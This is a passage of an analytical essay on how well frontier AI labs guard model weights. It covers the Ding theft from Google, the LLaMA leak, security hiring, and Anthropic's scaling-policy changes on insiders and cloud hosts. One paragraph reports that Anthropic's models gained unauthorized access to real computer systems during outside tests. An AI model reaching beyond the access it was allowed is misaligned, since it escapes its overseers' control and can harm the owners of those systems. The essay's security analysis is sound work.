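Aschenbrenner's essay cites a theft at Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any company with a leading lab. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He pasted the contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which prosecutors said helped him evade immediate detection.

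The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a single supercomputer for training large models, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Ding took no model weights, and most of the material concerned the machines that train models, not the design of the models. A thief would have needed chip manufacturing and a data centre to make full use of it.

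Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large models on many chips at once. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

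On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. He did not mention the earlier files. Google found those only on about 29 December, when it searched the history of his network activity after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The earliest uploads were nineteen months old.

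According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The indictment describes Google's security at length, including guards, cameras, two-factor authentication, limits on who could open the files, and a system that compared where employees badged in with where they logged in. Prosecutors had a legal reason to describe these measures in detail, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Even so, the measures went beyond basic protection. They failed because Ding was allowed to read the files, and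 because the record of his uploads was of little use until someone had a reason to examine it. A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge on three days in December to make him appear to be in the office. Google discovered this from camera footage on about 29 December.

### From espionage to theft

The charges became public on 6 March 2024, just over two months after Google discovered the files. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported four counts of trade secret theft. The February 2025 indictment replaced them with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

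At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyer told the jury of the documents, "He never used them, he never transferred them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors pointed to his application for a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said his product would help China match international levels of computing power. The jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts, and the Justice Department announced the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

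On 20 August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts. In remarks quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. At most, Chhabria said, Ding had by late 2023 developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

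On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave the fine as $25,000. The restitution is close to the annual salary Rongshu had offered him, excluding bonus and stock.

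The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had funded it, and three related entities. It did so under a law against significant theft of American trade secrets, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

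As things stand, the best-documented theft from a company with a frontier lab is not a proven case of state espionage, and it is stronger evidence of the threat from insiders than of the threat from foreign agencies. But the ruling makes the case more worrying in one respect. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If such a theft could go undetected for nineteen months, a trained agent who avoided investor conferences might never have been caught.

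Federal and California law forbid OpenAI from refusing to hire Chinese nationals because of their nationality. Policy researchers also told the Times that excluding foreign talent could seriously slow American AI, since China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, accepted that hiring the best people "comes with some risks". Limits on how much any one person can copy would apply to every employee, regardless of nationality or motive.

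### The leak of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to academics and other researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that banned commercial use. On 3 March, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies and said that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it stood by its decision to share the models with researchers.

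Meta had already sent the file to outsiders and relied on their promise not to pass it on, so the leak didn't require a break-in. The risk of a leak grows with each recipient. If each has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping the file private, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients leaks it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Fifty is the number of people RAND would allow to work directly with the weights at SL3. With 500 recipients, the chance is about 92 per cent. The file was also easy to move. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, which at two bytes each come to 130 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop's hard drive.

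A leak like this also differs from espionage in who gets the model. The LLaMA weights became available to everyone at once, so Meta and the press knew within days, and no single rival gained an advantage. Within a couple of weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had used the smallest to build a chatbot for less than $600. In July 2023, Meta itself dropped most of the restrictions when it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses.

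The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its early customers posted a compressed copy of an older model whose weights Mistral had not published. In both cases the weights leaked from people the developer had given them to, so stronger defences at the developer's own offices would not have prevented either leak.

### Which came first, the warnings or the incidents

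| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 |
| Google's chip and data-centre files | May 2022 to May 2023 | About 29 December 2023 | 6 March 2024 |
| Meta's LLaMA weights | By 3 March 2023 | Within days | Within days |

These incidents cannot explain why people first took lab security seriously. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post came out in 2019, Ladish and Heim's in May 2022 and Bloomfield's career review in January 2023, all before any of the three incidents became public. RAND's interim report appeared in 2023, before the news of the Google and OpenAI incidents. The LLaMA leak came a month before 80,000 Hours made security a priority path in April 2023, but the announcement relied on the 2019 arguments and on what employers had said about hiring.

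OpenAI's staff knew of the intrusion long before the public did, and some of the people RAND interviewed worked at frontier labs. Private knowledge of incidents, at OpenAI or elsewhere, may have shaped the later warnings, but it could not have shaped the 2019 post, which was based on a forecast.

The incidents probably got more people interested in the security of AI labs. In June 2023, two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had weighed the risks before releasing LLaMA. The Ding case brought in federal prosecutors and later the State Department, and Aschenbrenner could cite an indictment, whereas earlier writers had only predictions. But ChatGPT drew attention to AI over the same months, and officials might have become interested without any thefts.

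The incidents also did little visible damage, so they are limited evidence of the danger. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology, and called the idea that it might speed up a bad actor later "really speculative". At the time, the company's security chief was spending much of his time protecting the model weights. Her view is consistent with that work if the aim was to have defences ready for later models, as Nevo and Aschenbrenner both argued.

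### Thefts that nobody has reported

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. The three incidents do not contradict that finding, but they show that it offers little reassurance. The OpenAI intrusion became public only because two people told a newspaper about it, and Google took nineteen months to discover a theft by one of its own engineers. At that pace, a company might not notice a theft that began at the start of 2025 until the second half of 2026, and it could then choose not to disclose it.

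The strength of the lack of reported thefts as evidence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a leading lab's weights have been stolen, and that such a theft would have had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or about 44 per cent. If the chance of publicity were 80 per cent, their estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. An 80 per cent chance is more realistic for a leak like LLaMA's, so it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody has posted the weights of a leading closed model online. For a copy held quietly by an intelligence agency, the chance of publicity may be well below 20 per cent, in which case the lack of reports is almost no evidence against a theft.

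## The security staff the labs hired

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the public learned of the intrusion at the company. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the NSA and the American military's Cyber Command until that February. He was the best known of several senior security people who joined frontier labs from 2023 onwards. Open Philanthropy had tried for sixteen months to hire one expert without success, but the labs recruited from Google, Palantir and the leadership of American intelligence.

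### Who joined, and to do what

Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in spring 2023 after 11 years at Google. According to VentureBeat, he was one of three senior leaders who reported to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his small team handled everything from data to physical security. Reporting to the chief executive helps because a security chief who answers to the head of engineering has to argue with their boss whenever a safeguard slows the engineers down.

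Clinton wanted the best security engineers who could quickly learn to protect AI, because "there are no AI security experts," as he told VentureBeat. Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped in 2019 that people worried about catastrophe would learn security. Clinton instead started with people who already knew security, an approach 80,000 Hours later recommended.

Matt Knight already led security at OpenAI when Dane Stuckey joined as chief information security officer in October 2024. Stuckey had held the same post at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. OpenAI had said a year earlier that it was investing in protection against insider threats, and in 2024 it advertised for an investigator to look for them among its staff.

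Nakasone, by contrast, joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which recommends safeguards but does not run them. A director can question a budget or take seriously a warning that managers have dismissed, and someone who has directed foreign espionage should be good at judging such warnings. OpenAI also said he would help it understand how AI could strengthen cyber defence, which concerns its products more than its own protection. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files in 2013, saw the appointment as a reason never to trust OpenAI.

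Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it can draw on Google's other security teams. It has also had its own senior security staff, including Vijay Bolina, a chief information security officer who also led cybersecurity research, and later John Flynn, a former security chief at Uber. Flynn's security role has also overlapped with research. In October 2025 he helped announce CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs flaws in software, including software Google does not own.

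### Tighter access inside OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted what its staff could see. While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model, employees could discuss the project in shared offices only after checking that everyone listening had clearance for it. OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms, and blocked internet connections it had not approved. It had hired more security staff and was guarding its data centres more heavily.

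The newspaper said that OpenAI sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Fingerprint scanners don't prevent that, because any customer can get those answers. The restrictions make more sense as protection for algorithmic insights. DeepSeek had shown how quickly a capable rival could use such insights, and the hacker had copied a forum full of them in 2023.

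In November 2026, five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). The staff thought controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology. Radar Digital's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI* (2026), lists code, research documents and internal tools among their worries, and includes the company's reply that it keeps sensitive systems protected.

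### Counting the people

Most of the usable figures concern Anthropic. Ladish saw its security team grow from two part-timers to a few dozen people by early 2024. That May, the company wrote that around 8 per cent of its employees worked in "security-adjacent" areas, and that it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. This agrees with Ladish's account, since 8 per cent would be 24 people at the company's late-2023 headcount of roughly 300, and 48 if that headcount had doubled.

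"Security-adjacent" probably covers more than the people who guard the weights. Even if it covered only them, Anthropic would have needed 1,250 employees for 8 per cent of its staff to equal the team of about 100 that RAND lists for SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading states.

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a hardening effort that took priority over other work where necessary, including research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

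Counting those 150 people as security staff would be a mistake, because they were on loan and reliability mostly means keeping the service running. If they split evenly among the three tasks, about 50 worked on security. The researchers who moved to "safeguards" may have been working to stop customers from misusing the models, which does little to prevent theft.

Other announcements about security concern work that may be worthwhile but does not make the lab's own model weights harder to steal. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, which sends engineers to defend power grids and water systems and scans open-source software for flaws. The next month, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on how AI can strengthen national security, and particularly on promoting its responsible use with American allies.

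Security budgets are harder to find than headcounts, so one can only estimate what a serious effort would cost. In 2024, Ladish's very rough guess was that top-level security would take a third of a company's budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. Its costs were therefore about $15 billion, and a third of that would be $5 billion a quarter.

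Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing to go public was that the company had $131 billion on hand, which would cover that bill for more than six years. But Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so the cash wasn't really spare. I am too unsure of either figure to call it a guess, but Ladish's figure of a third is probably too high for a company this large, because the cost of guarding a file of weights need not rise in proportion to sales.

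Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026) also bears on whether such spending is allowed. It explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct affects. An ordinary company might struggle to justify a security measure that costs more than it saves. Anthropic's directors can point to the harm a theft would do to everyone else, although their duty doesn't specify how much they must spend.

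### The 2019 forecast

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that demand for security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk would more likely than not exceed 25 by 2029, and could plausibly exceed 75. Whether the forecast has already come true depends on which security staff are counted as working in such roles.

| Who counts | Evidence | Over 25? | Over 75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All security staff at frontier labs | A few dozen at Anthropic alone by early 2024 | Yes | Almost certainly |
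| Full-time equivalents in neglected AI security work | 40 to 60, by Chaver's estimate | Yes | No |
| Everyone who has contributed significantly to that work | About 120, by Chaver's estimate | Yes | Yes |

The second row is closest to what they meant. On that reading, the lower threshold was reached about three years early, and the higher one remains unresolved.

The forecast and the table are only loosely comparable. The forecast was about demand, which includes unfilled posts, while the table mostly counts people at work. The forecast also covered biosecurity and the needs of funders, and it was limited to work focused on catastrophic risk, which can't be identified from a job title.

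Growth makes security headcounts even harder to interpret. Anthropic did not exist in 2019. If a lab grows from 300 employees to 3,000 and keeps 8 per cent of them on security, its security staff rises from 24 to 240 without security becoming a higher priority. Zabel and Muehlhauser partly allowed for this, since their higher figure depended on larger projects and much fiercer attacks. The projects did grow, but outsiders cannot check whether the attacks became much fiercer, because labs seldom disclose them.

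The forecast was right about the direction but somewhat underestimated the speed. It did not predict that the labs would have enough security staff.

### Firms and forums around the labs

Some of the work went to outside organizations, which can serve several labs at once. Open Philanthropy had tried to fill roughly the same job with one person.

The best funded is Irregular, which was founded as Pattern Labs in 2023 and renamed in September 2025, when it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, wrote RAND's 2024 report with Nevo and colleagues, but much of the firm's published work measures how well AI models can hack. OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests in the reports they issue with new models. Irregular has also worked on protecting AI systems. In 2025 it published a paper with Anthropic on confidential inference,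 which means running a model inside hardware that shields both the customer's data and the model's weights.

The SL5 Task Force, which drew up the draft standard of May 2026, works only on protection against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, hosts it, and decision-makers from the labs take part. Taking part does not commit a lab to building anything, but the designs depend on how researchers actually use the weights, which a group made up only of outsiders would have had to guess.

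The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee in June that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. That autumn, Anthropic was earning $10 million in revenue about every 80 minutes.

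The forum's money may be less useful than the agreement all six members have signed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such a private channel would have let OpenAI warn its rivals about the 2023 intrusion without making it public. But Meserole, who directs the forum, asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests that lawyers still hold some information back.

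Meserole also disagreed, in effect, with Clinton's view that AI security is a completely new field. The forum holds that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and that access controls, layered defences, hired attackers and constant monitoring remain the foundation. Both views fit RAND's scale, on which only the upper levels go far beyond ordinary good practice. If Meserole is right that these measures are the foundation, the shortage of AI specialists is a poor excuse for a lab that has not yet adopted them.

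Labs now also bring in outsiders for short projects. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would join its next internal "security sprint" and use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in its systems. This avoids part of the hiring problem, but permanent staff still have to fix what the researchers find.

### Why the labs hired them

Anthropic's earliest security work is hard to explain as a way to win sales. The company had no customers to reassure when Ladish was helping to build the security team, before Claude went on the market in March 2023. Ladish already knew the 2019 argument, having commented on the draft. But investors had already put in hundreds of millions of dollars and would have wanted their property protected whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

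Commercial value better explains the growth in security staff that followed. Anthropic had raised over $7 billion by late 2023. When it joined the stock market in November 2026, investors valued it at about $2 trillion, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). A company worth that much would employ a lot of security staff even if nobody there had worried about an AI catastrophe. In a 2024 statement, the company tied the growth of its security staff to the models' economic value to attackers. Clinton said that he cared more about keeping the technology from dangerous people, which may well be true, but either motive would lead the company to hire the same kind of staff.

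Customers want something slightly different from a lab's security staff. Large businesses often ask a supplier for proof of good security before handing over their data, so a lab that wants their business has to hire people who can provide that proof. Those people protect customer records first, but the hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 didn't take any customer records.

Government pressure came too late to explain the first appointments. The White House order requiring developers to report how they protected their weights was issued in October 2023, about half a year after Clinton started. It may have mattered more to later appointments. A former NSA director is useful both to a company that fears spies and to one that wants to sell to the government, so Nakasone's appointment alone doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive.

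In 2026, Anthropic gave three reasons for moving so many engineers at once. It said that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, that its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale its old controls could not handle, and that it was adding infrastructure too fast for a security team of fixed size. These engineering reasons are more persuasive than a general statement of concern because the company paused most new products to act on them.

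### Whether the hiring kept pace

Nevo had said in late 2023 that the industry was not on track to protect weights against the attackers who would want them in a few years. He praised the people in the labs but criticised the rate of improvement. More hiring does not solve that problem if models become attractive targets faster than defences improve. By April 2026, Anthropic had similarly concluded that its own exposure was growing faster than its defences.

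Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees who took their concerns to the company's leaders came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The sources are anonymous and some have left the company, so their accounts may give too much weight to its worst years. Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its strategy. But the complaint is what one would expect from the economics of a race, and the sources had no obvious reason to make their accounts fit that expectation.

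In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. The company called the device sophisticated and asked its AI models to identify it, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI Says It Found A 'Sophisticated Recording Device' Hidden In Its Offices*. The discovery can be read as a security failure, because someone got a microphone into a room where executives talk, or as a success, because someone else was looking for one.

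Anthropic's months of hardening also left a gap. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside organization, whose test environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, but admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence for such tests and that the spring hardening effort had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

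## What the labs promised in writing, and what Anthropic delivered

By the time Anthropic admitted that its hardening effort had overlooked outside evaluations, it had been making public promises about its security for almost three years. Other labs make similar promises, usually in documents called frontier safety policies. In them, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the protections it intends to have in place for a model with those abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy. All but one, the Korean firm Naver, included measures to protect model weights.

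### Five policies compared

The table shows what five of these companies had promised by late 2025.

| Company | Protection for the weights | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong protection against most attackers, with a list of groups in and out of scope | Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels from about SL2 to about SL4, as recommendations | Rises with the model's abilities, up to AI research with almost no people involved |
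| OpenAI | A "High" standard with no RAND level or list of attackers, and a "Critical" one to be written later | Models that significantly increase existing risks from weapons, hacking or AI that improves itself |
| Meta | Access for a small group, plus protection against hacking and theft | Models above its high and critical risk thresholds |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not a state | The company's critical model information |

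Only Google DeepMind tied RAND's levels to what its own models could do. It recommended roughly SL3 slightly before AI had more or less replaced people in AI research, and roughly SL4, which is meant to stop ordinary operations by leading states, once it had. But it stressed that these were recommendations for the whole industry, and that it might not follow them if other companies didn't.

OpenAI's standard covers sensible subjects, such as limiting access and auditing, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had met it. Meta promised the strictest protection only as far as it was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI named the attacker it meant to stop, so a tester could at least check its defenses against that attacker.

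In 2025, a watchdog that follows these policies argued that the companies were not planning to secure their most critical models, since their plans stopped at SL3 or SL4. It reasoned that if a spy agency could immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up AI research, the developer could not put safety first without losing the race. The watchdog accepted that SL5 was not yet necessary, but thought it would take at least a couple of years to build, so a lab that didn't start until it needed SL5 would be too late.

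The same critic understood why no company would build SL5 alone, and so asked only that labs prepare to switch to it quickly if needed and state openly what security they would consider right if they had no competitors.

Both have happened to some extent. Staff from several labs have taken part in the SL5 Task Force. Anthropic has prototyped a more isolated way of working, and it now publishes a separate list of what the whole industry should do, though the list stops at about SL4. In the same rewrite that introduced the list, Anthropic dropped its own promise to reach such a level regardless of its competitors.

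Anthropic gets most of the criticism below partly because it put the most in writing. Nobody can show that a company broke a security promise if the company never specified which attackers it would defend against or what measures it would take.

### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own.

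Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would secure the weights so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could not do so "without significant expense". The promise about non-state attackers excluded about ten groups with the resources of a state. The measures came from a summary of RAND's then-unpublished report and included central storage, access through software that doesn't hand over the file, and approval by more than one person. Anthropic also promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it, so the first version covered algorithmic insights as well as weights.

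Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models improved faster than its security. If a model turned out to have already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, but only after consulting governments.

The promise about states was weaker than it may sound, because a "significant expense" for a company could be negligible for an intelligence agency. It still required Anthropic to make some effort against spies who specifically targeted its weights.

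An October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced many of the specific security measures with a description of the result they should achieve. It also specified which attackers Anthropic should defend against. In the May 2025 version, these were hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who were not targeting a particular victim. States that specifically targeted Anthropic were now out of scope, because the company reasoned that an ASL-3 model would not make them much more dangerous than they already were.

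That argument is fairly persuasive for biological weapons, since a state with its own weapons programme gains little from a model that helps beginners. It doesn't address the other worry about theft, which is that a rival state would catch up in AI.

### ASL-3 takes effect, and covers fewer insiders

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but could no longer rule this out. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Other careful companies already used many of these controls. The most unusual one, which Anthropic called "preliminary", limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights.

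Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning staff who worked for a capable foreign intelligence service. The new text excluded everyone a state had compromised and all "sophisticated insiders". That second term depended on access rather than skill, and included anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees who had no such access and could not request it.

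Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the official reason in its list of changes. ASL-3 was meant to prevent large numbers of people from using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, than through theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, it thought insider theft added little to the overall risk.

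The weakness in this reasoning is that one thief can give the weights to everyone. When a single person posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, anyone could download them within hours. An employee who did the same with Claude Opus 4 would have given many people a model whose safeguards they could easily remove, and Anthropic could not have fixed that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The reasoning works better for an insider who quietly sells the weights to one buyer.

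The change came just before Anthropic had to meet the standard, so critics suspected that the company couldn't. They also argued that a lab that can't stop its insiders can't stop many outsiders either, because a hacker can take over an insider's computer or account. Anthropic had a partial answer, because the standard still covered criminal hackers, even those using an employee's login, and several of the company's controls make a stolen login less useful.

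ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but RAND expected a lab at SL3 to defend itself against insiders. After May 2025, a lab could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard while remaining vulnerable to theft by the people with the most direct access to the weights.

### Whether the cloud companies count as insiders

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude in its data centres, as Amazon and Google already did. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded that the company was probably breaking its own policy. He started from the policy's list of attackers in scope, which included corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host the model.

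If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered the theft of Claude's weights, the company's own staff would control the building, the cameras and the access logs. They could alter the logs, or redirect traffic so that a new copy of Claude starts on a machine of their choosing. A competent team with unlimited physical access to the running machine could then read the weights from its memory. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to prevent this, and Habryka noted that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

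He did not think such a theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and said he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. He complained that the company had not done what it promised.

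Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. In a brief email, he added that the May change on insiders dealt with Habryka's concern. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who had since joined Anthropic to work on the policy, agreed that the attack was out of scope. He also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

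Much of the argument was then about what "insider" meant. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that seemed to include anyone with authorized access. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many of whom knew something about security, and none thought the word covered a cloud company's staff. As Habryka understood it, Karnofsky's reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't accept that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access.

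The risk of theft rises with the size of the group. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be under 1 per cent with 75 people and about 22 per cent with 2,500.

Karnofsky later gave a different account, saying that Anthropic did defend against partners' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that it defended against them well, though he had not checked the details himself. This is a better answer than a broad definition of "insider", but it depends on whether someone with physical access can get the weights out.

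A commenter thought that staff at a well-run cloud company could not get at a customer's data. Amazon designed its Nitro hardware so that none of its own staff, however senior, can read that data, and an outside security firm had found no gaps in Amazon's claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to a machine have a long record of defeating such protections. Neither side had tested the machines that run Claude. Without a test, outsiders had only Anthropic's word that it was keeping its promise, and its two representatives had given slightly different explanations of how it was doing so.

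Karnofsky conceded that he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He had also come to think the policy was too specific, because nobody could know years ahead which measures would matter most.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise

The next major version, 3.0, appeared on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

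The second list includes roughly RAND's SL4, which Anthropic recommends for any developer whose model could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or could automate AI research. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan at that point is to finish some ambitious security research projects and monitor its internal work much more closely, but the plan doesn't specify a security level.

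The official reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused development to improve its security while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced enormous costs, or even a pause, if it declared that a model had reached a higher threshold. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt this pressure, though he didn't think the company had given in to it.

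He also saw no plausible way to protect the weights from determined states within two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the higher thresholds in that time. His view fits RAND's 2024 estimate that such protection would take around five years.

The case against the change is that a promise is most useful when it has become hard to keep. The 2023 policy gave security staff a strong argument inside the company, because training might have to stop if security was not ready. Anthropic now calls its security plans "public goals" and says it will grade its own progress. Karnofsky expected embarrassment and annoyed managers to create most of the same pressure, and thought people try harder to meet a target they believe they can reach. He may be right about targets, but a company can tolerate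 a lot of embarrassment to avoid falling behind its competitors.

Anthropic's policy now rests on the expectation Nova DasSarma voiced in 2022, that people would build dangerous models even if they couldn't protect them.

Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong protections and Anthropic doesn't. To apply either promise, Anthropic must know a good deal about other labs' work, and labs reveal very little about their security. Anthropic could easily be in neither situation, or be unable to tell whether it is.

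### Ten controls, and the attackers they leave out

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, said that the company's programme was designed to protect the weights of ASL-3 models from most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The programme's scope excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as states able to attack through chains of new zero-days. The report kept the earlier definition of a sophisticated insider, which left unclear whether a cloud company's staff could be one.

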